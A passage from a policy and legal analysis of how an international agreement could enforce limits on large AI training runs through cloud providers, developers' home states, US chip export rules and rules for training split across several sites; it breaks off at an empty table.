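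If P rejects the defense, the provider faces punishment whatever it does. This is easier to justify for a provider that signs a new contract in H after the treaty takes effect, because it knows the risk and can stay away. P could also require its providers' head offices to keep the power to suspend accounts, and members could agree not to enforce damages that H's courts award against a provider for obeying P. Providers with existing contracts would need some time to adjust or leave. But the run in the worked case could be completed within the 90 days that the US rule gives existing data centers to obtain a licence. Any grace period should therefore cover the provider's business in H but not training runs above the limit.

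## The home state of the developer

If H shuts down the cluster or P closes the account, the developer still has its engineers, its code and probably a recent copy of the weights, so it can look for chips elsewhere. An agreement could therefore apply its limit to the developer and assign each training run to the home state of the company that orders it, wherever the chips are and whoever rents them out. China would be responsible for a run on ByteDance's chips in Norway, and State D would be responsible for the run in the worked case.

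The nationality principle permits this, as it does for providers. The difficulty is identifying a developer's home state. Even ByteDance is not obviously Chinese. Its founder is Chinese and important parts of its business are in China, but according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, its top company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

### Six tests and three companies

Laws and treaties use at least six tests of a company's nationality, and they come apart once a developer has ties to more than one state. Suppose that State N has not joined the agreement, but members still let its companies rent chips. Three developers with roots in D make use of N:

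- A company in D forms a subsidiary in N, owns all of it and has it sign for the chips, much as ByteDance did with Spring in Singapore.
- The founders of a company in D put a new holding company on top of the group, with its registered office and a small headquarters in N. They keep most of the shares, and they and their engineers go on working in D.
- A company from D and a company from P each own 40% of a joint venture that has its managers in N. An investment fund from N owns the other 20%.

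| Test | What it looks at | Subsidiary | Moved holding company | Joint venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | The law under which the founders formed the company | N | N | N |
| Real seat | Where managers actually run the company | N, or D if the parent decides everything | D | N |
| Headquarters | The official main office | N | N | N |
| Ultimate parent | The headquarters of the company at the top of the ownership chain | D | N | N, because it has no parent |
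| Majority ownership | The home of whoever owns more than half | D | D | No state |
| Effective control | The home of whoever decides important matters in practice | D | D | D, P or both, depending on the partners' contract |

A developer can satisfy the incorporation and headquarters tests in a state of its choice by filing some paperwork and renting an office. The ultimate-parent test prevents it from changing its home state through a subsidiary, the cheapest of the three arrangements, but not through a new holding company. The majority-ownership test stops working once the founders sell enough shares to investors from other states.

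Effective control is the hardest test to escape and to apply. China's Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment give a typical definition. An investor with less than half of a company still controls it if the investor's votes can strongly influence the board's decisions, or if the investor can strongly influence the company's operations, staffing, finances or technology by other means. An official may have to read a private shareholders' agreement to determine whether an investor has this influence.

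### The classical answer in *Barcelona Traction*

International law traditionally treats a company as a national of the state where it is incorporated. The leading case concerned Barcelona Traction, a company incorporated in Canada that supplied electricity in Spain. After a Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, Belgium brought a claim against Spain, arguing that Belgians owned 88% of the shares. The International Court of Justice (1970) rejected the claim because only Canada, the company's national state, could bring it.

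The Court assigned a company to the state under whose law it was formed and where it has its registered office. It acknowledged that some states also look at management or share ownership before they protect a company, but found that no test of a "genuine connection" had won general acceptance. It also noted that Barcelona Traction had been under Canadian law for over 50 years and kept its accounts and share register in Canada, so the judgment leaves some doubt about whether registration alone is enough to assign a company to a state.

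In 2006, the United Nations International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, proposed an exception for such companies. A company counts as a company of another state, rather than the state where it was incorporated, if nationals of that other state control it, its management and financial control are both there, and it has no substantial business where it was incorporated. The holding company in N would count as a company of D under this exception, but it could change that by opening a substantial business in N or moving its financial control to a third state.

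*Barcelona Traction* decided which state may bring a claim on a company's behalf, not which state may regulate it. The Court wanted to avoid rival claims by every state whose nationals hold shares. Such overlap is less of a problem for an agreement to limit training, because two members that forbid the same run do not contradict each other. The Court also accepted that the law sometimes looks behind a company to its owners, for instance "to prevent the evasion of legal requirements". It pointed out that states can protect shareholders by treaty, and members could likewise agree on a wider test for developers.

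### The US rule on affiliates

The "affiliates rule" of BIS, the US export control agency, is a modern example of a wider test. The United States keeps lists of foreign companies that need a licence to receive certain American goods. Under the affiliates rule, a foreign company faces the same restrictions if listed companies own 50% or more of it (Friedman, Connor and colleagues, 2025, *BIS Expands Impact of U.S. Export Controls with 50 Percent Rule*). If its owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, indirect stakes count, and the stakes of several listed owners are added together.

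If the United States has listed the company in D, the rule also covers its wholly owned subsidiary in N. It covers the joint venture only if the fund with the other 20% is also listed, because the company's 40% stake is too small on its own. A large minority stake is only a "red flag" that calls for more checks.

The rule extends from a listed company down to the companies it owns, so it does not automatically cover a new holding company placed above the listed one, or a sister company in N that the new parent forms. Paul, Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions* notes that BIS advises extra caution with parents of listed companies, but this advice is weaker than a licence requirement.

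The rule is stricter about missing information. A seller that knows of a listed owner must find out the owner's exact percentage stake, and generally needs a licence if it cannot. An agreement could apply the same requirement to cloud providers, so that a developer could not benefit from hiding its owners.

The affiliates rule took effect on September 29, 2025. On November 10, BIS suspended it for a year as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to suspend its new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The suspension applied to companies from all countries (Thompson Hine, *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule*, 2025). The rule would have returned automatically on November 10, 2026, according to Egan, Fisch and colleagues' *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*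 (2025). On November 9, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. As of early December 2026, the rule is not in force, but it will return in January unless BIS acts again.

A government can thus trade away a restriction on foreign companies when it wants something else from their home state. An agreement that relied on such restrictions would need to stop members from dropping them in bilateral deals.

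### Manus and the attempt to leave China

Manus tested whether an AI company can escape its home state's authority by moving abroad. It makes an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself. Engineers at a Beijing company developed the early version, according to press reports cited by Chambers. The founders set up a company in Singapore, and in mid-2025 they moved the headquarters and most of the Chinese staff there. By December, Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. On December 29, it announced it was joining the American company Meta, in a deal worth more than $2 billion.

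Manus was by then Singaporean by incorporation, headquarters and probably real seat. On April 27, 2026, however, China's National Development and Reform Commission announced a decision prohibiting the acquisition and ordering the parties to undo it (Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*, 2026). According to the law firm O'Melveny, the decision is a single sentence without reasons. The firm infers the legal ground from the office that issued the decision, which administers the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment.

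The Measures cover investment that foreigners make "directly or indirectly" in China, including investment that gives them control of companies with key technologies. An investor that has already gone ahead with a prohibited deal must sell its shares or assets and restore the earlier situation, and it cannot appeal. In January, China's commerce ministry had said it would also assess the deal under the rules on technology exports, data transfers and investment abroad, but the authorities have not publicly found that any of these rules applied.

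It is not obvious how an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one counts as investment in China. The decision refers to the Manus "project" and names no company. Chambers suggests that the regulator treated the early work in Beijing, the move and the sale as one continuous matter, which gave China a territorial connection. Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, similarly thinks in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that the regulator put substance before form and regarded the technology and the team as still Chinese. Both explanations are reconstructions, but if they are right, China applied something like a seventh test, based on where a project originated.

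Meta complied. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to wind down their use of the product, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). By September, Manus was operating independently again under its founders, TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported.

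China's power over the people involved may have mattered as much as its legal theory. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that officials had advised two Manus executives not to leave China for the time being, although the commerce ministry said it was not aware of this. An order from Beijing might have achieved less if the founders and all their assets had been beyond China's reach.

The case shows that moving the headquarters does not reliably end a home state's influence, but it is weaker evidence that a home state could stop a training run. China blocked a sale, which the parties could largely reverse, and did so 119 days after the announcement. The 90-day run in the worked case would have finished a month earlier. The ordinary review periods in the Measures add up to 105 working days, or 21 weeks, but parties may not carry out the investment during a review. A limit on training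 would likewise need to bar large runs from starting before approval.

### If the developer's state is a member

One of the developer rule's two uses is to let a member regulate its own companies abroad. If D joins the agreement and H stays out, D must stop its developer from training in H, which the territorial rule does not require.

D can freeze the company's accounts, prosecute engineers who log in from D, and order the directors to end the run. The order still applies if the developer moves to another cluster, so the developer cannot legally resume the run there from a saved copy. It also covers machines that the developer owns in H, which the provider rule does not cover.

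A foreign subsidiary is only a small obstacle, because D can order the parent in D to make the subsidiary stop without claiming authority over a company formed in N. If the founders move the holding company to N, D can still act against everyone who works in D. Once they have all left, D can apply its criminal law to its citizens abroad, but it may have to wait for them to return before it can arrest them.

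D's larger problem is learning about the run, because the provider's records, the power meters and the chips are all abroad. D could require its developers to declare every large rental, anywhere in the world, before they sign. The contract in the worked case, estimated at about $86 million, should be hard to hide from auditors, though a subsidiary could pay for it with money already abroad.

The rule also depends on D's willingness to enforce it, perhaps against one of its most valuable companies. If D enforces it half-heartedly, the other members will find that hard to prove. They could ask to see the developer's records in D, but they could not inspect the data center in H.

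A developer that expects strict enforcement may leave before it starts a run. Manus moved with a staff of about a hundred, and a larger developer would presumably find moving harder. A member could regulate the departure itself. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese body for export control research, reports that China's rules on investment abroad took effect on July 1, 2026, and apply to Chinese companies, organizations and residents. Investors must also comply with China's rules on exporting technology and data. D could similarly require approval before a developer moves its code or interim weights to a company abroad.

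The agreement could also borrow the idea of a continuing project. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, a company that re-forms in another state becomes a new legal person, so a ban addressed only to the old company might lapse. If the ban applied to the project, it would bind whoever took over the code, the interim weights or most of the team. However, nobody can say in advance how much connection is enough, a weakness Chambers also sees in China's approach. Drafters could reduce the uncertainty by naming the assets that count and setting a period, perhaps two years, after which a company that has moved is free of its old state's rule.

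### If the developer's state stays out

In the worked case as it stands, D is not a member, so assigning the run to D makes a state that has accepted no limit responsible for it. Unless another state acts, the run is no more restricted than it was under the territorial rule.

Other states can also use the developer rule to identify whom to exclude. P could forbid its providers from renting large clusters to any developer from D. The US remote-access rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses nationality in this way by requiring a licence when the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in certain countries.

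P already has to stop its provider from supplying a banned run, whoever the customer is, so exclusion adds to the provider rule mainly when the provider cannot tell a banned run from harmless work, or when the developer splits its computing among several providers. A provider that refuses all large customers from D does not have to work out which of them are telling the truth.

The drawback is that D's other companies lose access for harmless work. Some of them might press D to join the agreement, which members may want. D might also retaliate, or its companies might become loyal customers of providers in non-member states.

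The choice of test matters more here than for D's own enforcement, because a provider in P has to apply it before signing and cannot question the customer's directors under oath. The ultimate-parent test is quick to apply but would not cover the holding company that moved. A 50% ownership test would cover that company if the founders' shares count, but it would not cover the joint venture. An effective-control test could cover both, but the provider would depend on documents that the customer chooses to show.

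Any fixed percentage also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. A 2024 US law required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or lose access to the US market. In the resulting joint venture, set up in January 2026, ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's 20% threshold. P could respond by excluding customers if any of the tests points to D or if their owners are unknown. It might hesitate to exclude the joint venture in the table, however, because companies from P and D own equal shares of it.

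In the worked case, such a rule would make P's provider turn the developer away before the run begins. The developer could then sign with a provider from H, which has no duty to ask where its customers come from.

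## Remote rental and control through the origin of the chips

A provider from H still has to buy chips, which in the worked case come from Nvidia. An agreement could therefore assign each run to the state whose company designed the chips, no matter who owns or rents them. The United States would then be responsible for both the run in the worked case and a run on ByteDance's chips in Norway. Export law is the obvious tool for such a rule because it can attach conditions to goods that have already left the country. But until November 2026, US export law did not cover the rental of chips.

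### Why rental was not an export

US export rules control items, meaning physical goods, software and technical information. Sellers need a licence to send listed items to certain countries or buyers. BIS, the export control agency, had to decide how these rules apply to a customer who uses a computer in another country without receiving it. In January 2009 it said in an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to its regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

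BIS took a similar view of software. A company could let foreigners use a controlled program on its American server without exporting it, as long as they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A cloud customer is in much the same position, since it sends data and gets back results while the chips stay where they are.

A seller therefore needed a licence to ship a single H100 to Beijing, but a company in Beijing could rent 20,000 of them in Malaysia without a licence. A developer mainly wants the model's weights, which it can download from a rented cluster as easily as from its own, so the distinction makes sense only if the aim is to control the chips themselves.

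### What Chinese developers rent

In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese company $1.2 billion to rent 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years. Carnegie stresses that these deals were neither secret nor illegal at the time.

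The total is much less certain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could increase China's AI computing capacity by more than 60%. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS, connects a similar percentage with reports of 670,000 rented H100-equivalents, which implies that China otherwise has about 1.1 million. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million, in which case the same rentals would add only 24%. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, gives a higher estimate of 1 million rented H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast was made in October, before the US rule changed.

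These figures are estimates and scenarios, not counts of contracts. Still, 670,000 H100-equivalents would support 33 simultaneous runs like the one in the worked case, so rental would matter for an agreement even if the true figure were a tenth as large.

Smuggled chips are a separate matter because they end up inside China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. Their public evidence is trade data, in which China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Part of the gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers. But servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average,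 which suggests AI hardware.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, but indictments and investigative reporting support only the bottom of that range. The SemiAnalysis trade figures exclude chips that a Malaysian company keeps and rents out to Chinese customers.

The distinction matters in the case of Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington for its links to China. Press reports put its deals for Nvidia chips at $12 billion and suggest that some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). At the time, it was lawful to keep such chips outside China and rent them to Chinese customers, but it was a crime to send them to China without a licence. The reports do not establish how many chips Megaspeed rented to Chinese customers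 or sent to China.

The White House accusation against Moonshot also involved both illegally obtained hardware and remote access in Thailand. A few days later, the enforcement arm of BIS began reviewing how Chinese AI companies access Nvidia chips abroad, according to an August Bloomberg story cited in Stanciuc (2026), *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. Officials were compiling one list of countries with black markets in chips and another of countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely. The second list was an odd task for an enforcement office because remote use was still legal.

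### The rule of November 19, 2026

The US government closed much of this gap with an interim final rule, published in the Federal Register at 91 FR 74970. The rule took effect on publication, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. According to Johnson, the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual advance notice.

The rule adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations. The section is an end-use control, an export rule that depends on what an item will be used for and by whom, instead of on where it is shipped. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its elements. A person needs a licence if all four of these conditions hold:

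1. The person exports, re-exports or transfers a covered item anywhere in the world. Covered items include advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology.
2. The person knows at the time that a data center will use the item to supply computing to customers of the kind described below.
3. The data center, alone or together with others linked to it, supplies those customers with more than 12,000,000 TPP.
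4. The customer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

The licence requirement still depends on a transaction in chips. The duty falls on the company that supplies the chips to the data center, or on the one that later puts them to a new use. An engineer in Beijing who logs in to a cluster in Norway exports nothing. Wiley Rein therefore finds that the rule narrows the old opinions considerably but does not fully overturn them. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule, not quite accurately, as treating remote access itself as an export.

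"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning here as in the US proposal of January 2024, so not asking who will rent the chips does not protect a seller. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

The licence requirement also applies when the chips' use changes after purchase. A data center that buys chips for local customers and later rents more than 12,000,000 TPP of them to a Chinese company needs a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Otherwise, a provider could avoid the requirement by buying chips for a local customer and replacing that customer with a Chinese company a month later.

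The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show users of online shops and social media. The exemption could matter a great deal for ByteDance, because TikTok depends on such a system. A provider would have to check that a customer who rents a cluster for recommendations does not use it to train a language model instead.

Data centers that already supplied Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions." This wording puts their future purchases at risk but does not clearly make the existing service illegal. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's statements about whether earlier deployments were legal could be challenged.

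A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of the eventual customer. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries and can add others to the list. The requirement does not apply to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the exporter reports the transaction. This exemption gives American providers an advantage over local ones in the five markets.

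BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, so the section does not ban Chinese rentals outright. Even so, Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a South Korean news report cited by Nanos and colleagues. Banks have reportedly paused loans for related projects, and data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. These reports are only a few weeks old, and some of the delayed business may resume once BIS starts issuing licences.

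Nvidia had begun to restrict rentals before the rule. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported a 51% non-Chinese quota for Nvidia's cloud partners abroad. If the quota applies to capacity, a partner with 20,000 H100s could still rent 9,800 to Chinese customers, about 13 times the amount that now requires a licence.

### How US law follows a chip made in Taiwan

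Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, and a shipment from there to Norway need not pass through the United States. The United States still claims authority over the shipment through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chips nearly always meet this test because chipmakers rely on American design software and manufacturing tools.

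An item must also meet a destination test. The text in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 makes this test very easy for advanced computing chips to meet, since it covers an item "destined to any location worldwide." The November 2026 rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, but kept the worldwide scope. If BIS had returned to a short list of destinations, a shipment from Taiwan to a data center in Norway might have fallen outside US law, and section 744.24 could not have applied to it.

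Many US export controls do not apply to a foreign-made product that contains only a small share of controlled American parts. Section 744.24 has no such exception, so a covered American chip remains subject to the rule even if a company in Malaysia builds it into a server there.

It is less clear that international law supports a claim this broad. The United States can forbid Nvidia to make a sale because Nvidia is an American company. This argument does not cover a Malaysian company that buys used servers from another Malaysian company and has never dealt with Nvidia. BIS cites threats to national security, such as weapons development and cyber-espionage, but the protective ground for jurisdiction does not fit an ordinary commercial training run.

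European governments disputed a similar claim in 1982, when the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Communities replied that goods and technology have no nationality and give a state no authority over the foreigners who hold them. The United States withdrew the measures within months.

Companies may comply even without a ruling on jurisdiction, because the United States can refuse them the next generation of chips. This threat works only on companies that expect to need more American chips.

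### What the threshold allows

One H100 counts as 15,824 TPP, so the threshold of 12,000,000 corresponds to about 758 H100s. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) uses practically the same ratio when it equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s. At the 40% utilization of the worked case, the largest cluster that needs no licence performs

758 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second

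It would take about 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP at this speed, and more than ten years to reach 10^26.

| Cluster | TPP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time for the run in the worked case | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 H100s | 1.3 million | 1 year | 62 years | 100 years |
| 758 H100s | 12 million | 39 days | 6.5 years | 10.6 years |
| 20,000 H100s | 316 million | 35 hours | 90 days | 146 days |

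Training on 8-bit numbers would roughly halve these times without changing the TPP.

The threshold is thus low enough to stop anyone from secretly training a near-frontier model on an unlicensed cluster, but far too high to enforce the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a Chinese developer could exceed that limit by renting 758 H100s for 39 days, at a cost of about $1.4 million, without any supplier needing a licence.

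An agreement with a limit of 10^24 FLOP would need a much lower threshold. Members would have to require a licence above about 80 H100s so that an unlicensed run of that size would take at least a year. Universities and ordinary companies would then have to submit many more applications. The draft's threshold for declared facilities is even lower, at 16 H100-equivalents, but it mainly requires members to monitor clusters and does not make every customer wait for a licence.

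### The Remote Access Security Act

Section 744.24 may be vulnerable in court because BIS said for years that cloud services were outside its regulations. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would remove the doubt by amending the 2018 Act to give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled items. The House has passed its version, H.R. 2683, and the Senate has its own, S. 3519. Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill among coming legislation on December 4, 2026.

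Whether BIS needs the bill is disputed. IAPS considers it necessary to secure the agency's authority over rented computing. Stanciuc, writing before the November rule, also thought it unclear whether BIS could police cloud contracts with powers designed for the movement of goods. The rule tries to avoid the problem by regulating the use of the chips, and BIS can argue that end-use controls have long covered what buyers do with exported goods.

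That argument is fairly strong when a seller ships new chips to a data center that it knows will serve a Chinese developer. It is weaker when the chips have been in the same data center for two years and only the customer changes. BIS treats this as a transfer, which under its regulations can include a new end use within the same country. A provider could reply that the end use, running a data center, has not changed and that the customer receives only a service. The bill would defeat that reply by letting BIS control the customer's access itself.

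It might also close a gap inside the United States. According to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies can legally build data centers there and use them from abroad. Section 744.24 does not appear to change this, because it concerns overseas data centers, and a chip that stays in the United States is not exported.

The two versions of the bill differ in the cloud services they cover. The Senate version covers only infrastructure as a service, in which the customer rents the machines and installs its own software. IAPS recommends also covering managed platforms, where the provider supplies the training software too, because the same customer could train its model there instead. This seems clearly right for a limit on training, since a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP produces the same kind of model whichever company installs the software.

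The House version also appears to cover software as a service, so it could give BIS authority over foreigners' use of finished American models as well as over the chips. The Commerce Secretary has already written to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals, but the letter did not make clear whether using a model online counted as an export. Congress could settle that question separately, because an agreement that limits training does not need control over who may use an online model.

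### How long dependence on US chips might last

Control through the chips' origin works only while developers have no good alternative to those chips. China is the most likely source of an alternative, but it is currently short of chips. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that the shortage is holding back Chinese AI companies, and cites one estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing capacity as China's entire AI industry.

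China seems less short of buildings and electricity than of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China and 56 in the United States. Measured by power, China therefore has over 40% as much capacity as the United States, but by Epoch AI's figures it has received only about 14% as much of the AI computing capacity added since 2022. The comparison is rough, because the power figures include data centers not used for AI, but it suggests that chips are the main bottleneck.

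Epoch AI also estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

The Huawei site has 7% of the computing power of the largest site, Colossus 2. It could still match the cluster in the worked case if Colossus 2 has at least 290,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 very probably does, given that xAI's first Colossus cluster already had 100,000 chips in 2024. There are therefore too few Huawei chips to replace Nvidia's across the whole market, but probably enough for one banned run. Unless China joined, an agreement that relied on Nvidia's position alone would already leave a gap there.

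Huawei could also sell chips to data centers in other non-member states. It probably has few to spare as long as Chinese developers go abroad because they cannot get enough chips at home. US law might still apply to these exports. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate its rules because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. But the United States could not punish a data center by withholding more Huawei chips.

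The restrictions may speed up this change by giving Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy Huawei's products. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may now train at home and run their finished models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would reverse the compromise Chinese companies commonly made before the rule and move training to a country where no provider needs BIS's permission.

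Chips already abroad will also remain useful for years, whatever happens to Nvidia's market share. The threat to withhold future supplies has little effect on an owner that is content with the chips it has.

### The worked case under the chip-origin rule

The cluster in the worked case has about 316 million TPP (20,000 × 15,824), roughly 26 times the threshold. Whether section 744.24 applies depends mainly on D.

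Suppose first that the United States lists D, as it does China. The seller needs a licence if it knows that the provider will serve the developer. If the provider bought the chips for somebody else, the provider needs the licence before it opens the developer's account. Neither H's refusal to join the agreement nor the provider's nationality changes this, so the developer gains nothing by switching from P's provider to one from H. Buying the chips outright does not help either, because sellers already needed a licence to supply companies headquartered in listed countries.

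If D is not on the list, section 744.24 does not apply, and the developer can rent 20,000 chips, or 200,000, and train a model of any size. The separate licence requirement for the five named countries would apply only if H were one of them, and only when the chips arrived there. The US rule restricts who may use a lot of computing, but it does not limit how much anyone may use for one model, which the agreement would do.

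| Variation on the worked case | Does section 744.24 require a licence? |
|---|---|
| D is a listed country | Yes, whether the provider is from P, H or elsewhere |
| D is not a listed country | No |
| D is listed, but the founders have moved the holding company to an unlisted state | Probably not, if the new headquarters is genuine |
| D is listed, and H is the United States | Apparently not |
| D is listed, and the developer rents only 758 H100s | No |
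| D is listed, and the cluster uses Huawei chips | Possibly, but the United States has little to withhold |

The United States could adapt the rule to an agreement by replacing the condition about the customer's home state with one about the size of the run. A supplier would then need a licence whenever it knew that a data center would use the chips for training above the agreed limit. The rule would cover developers from every country, and they could no longer avoid it by moving a holding company. US export rules already contain end-use controls of this kind for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

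The supplier would have to find out more, though. A customer's headquarters is usually on public record before the sale, but the customer can misstate or change the planned size of a training run. The licence would have to require the data center to monitor its customers and report to BIS for as long as it uses the chips.

If the provider ignored the rule, American officials could not enter the data center in H, but they could prosecute anyone involved who came within reach of US courts, cut the provider off from new chips, and pressure H. A provider that hopes to stay in business for ten years would probably not risk this for an $86 million contract, but one that D's government had set up for a single run might.

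All of this also assumes the United States belongs to the agreement and wants to enforce it. If it stays out, the other members cannot use its export law, although Taiwan, whose companies make the chips, or the Netherlands, whose companies make some of the essential machines, might adopt similar controls. If it joins, the US government alone decides on every licence. It could approve a banned run by a friendly company, or trade the rule away as it did with the affiliates rule. The agreement should therefore forbid members to license any run above the limit, and give other members access to the licence records so that they can check compliance.

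## Runs split across several sites and countries

The rules so far mostly assume that a run uses one cluster, which H can shut down and a supplier can count. In the second variant of the worked case, the same run uses three data centers in three countries. "The state where the data center stands" then describes three states, and whether the run exceeds a FLOP limit depends on which sites' compute officials add together.

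### One coordinator or many contributors

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) write in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy discussions often confuse two ways of splitting a run. In distributed training, one organization coordinates the work at several distant sites. In decentralized training, many people or companies contribute chips, and no central owner directs them.

Large companies split their runs mainly because of electricity. The biggest runs need well over 100 megawatts and may need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to get in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in several data centers, as Google did with Gemini 1.5, though the distances between the sites are not public. Smaller customers can now buy a similar arrangement. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* that WhiteFibre sells access to two data centers 83 kilometers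 apart that work as a single cluster.

Decentralized projects usually want to build models that no large company owns. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues found that none had become fully decentralized, and this still seems true of two prominent runs from 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run of the same name, which anyone with suitable chips could join, though a program called a validator scored the contributions and chose which ones to use. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, which was also open to anyone, though a single gatekeeper program admitted each computer. A regulator looking for somebody to give orders to would probably start with whoever runs these programs.

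### How separate copies become one model

In a conventional cluster, the chips exchange their corrections to the weights after every training step, and each chip waits for the others. This takes extremely fast links. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the weights.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for a few dozen steps.
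3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved from the common starting point and sends out the difference.
4. The system averages these differences and updates the common weights, and every site starts the next round from the result.

For Covenant-72B, the update was

new θ = θ − α × average of (θ − θᵣ)

Here θ stands for the common weights at the start of the round, θᵣ for the weights at site r after its own training, and α for the size of the update. If α is 1, the new weights are the average of the sites' weights. For example, if one weight starts at 0.50 and three sites move it to 0.47, 0.44 and 0.53, the merged weight is 0.48.

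The sites need much less bandwidth because they communicate rarely and can compress what they send. In Covenant-72B, contributors trained for 30 steps between exchanges and compressed their updates by a factor of more than 146. Each round had 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. Upload speeds were at most 110 megabits per second, which an ordinary business connection can provide.

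Google's version, Decoupled DiLoCo, reduced the required bandwidth from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second in a simulation with eight data centers (Douillard, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, 2026).

The copies diverge between merges, which could make the final model worse. Google found almost no loss, with models trained this way averaging 64.1% on its benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. But the detailed comparisons in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) only cover models with up to 9 billion parameters, so they are fairly weak evidence about models a hundred times larger.

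Pluralis-8B splits the data and also divides the model into seven consecutive stages. Each contributor's computer holds one stage, so no contributor ever has the complete model. The computer passes its results to another that holds the next stage. Several computers hold copies of the same stage and occasionally average their weights.

### The largest published runs

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 72 × 10^9 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The other estimates in the table use the same rule.

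| Run | Sites or contributors | Parameters and tokens | Estimated FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
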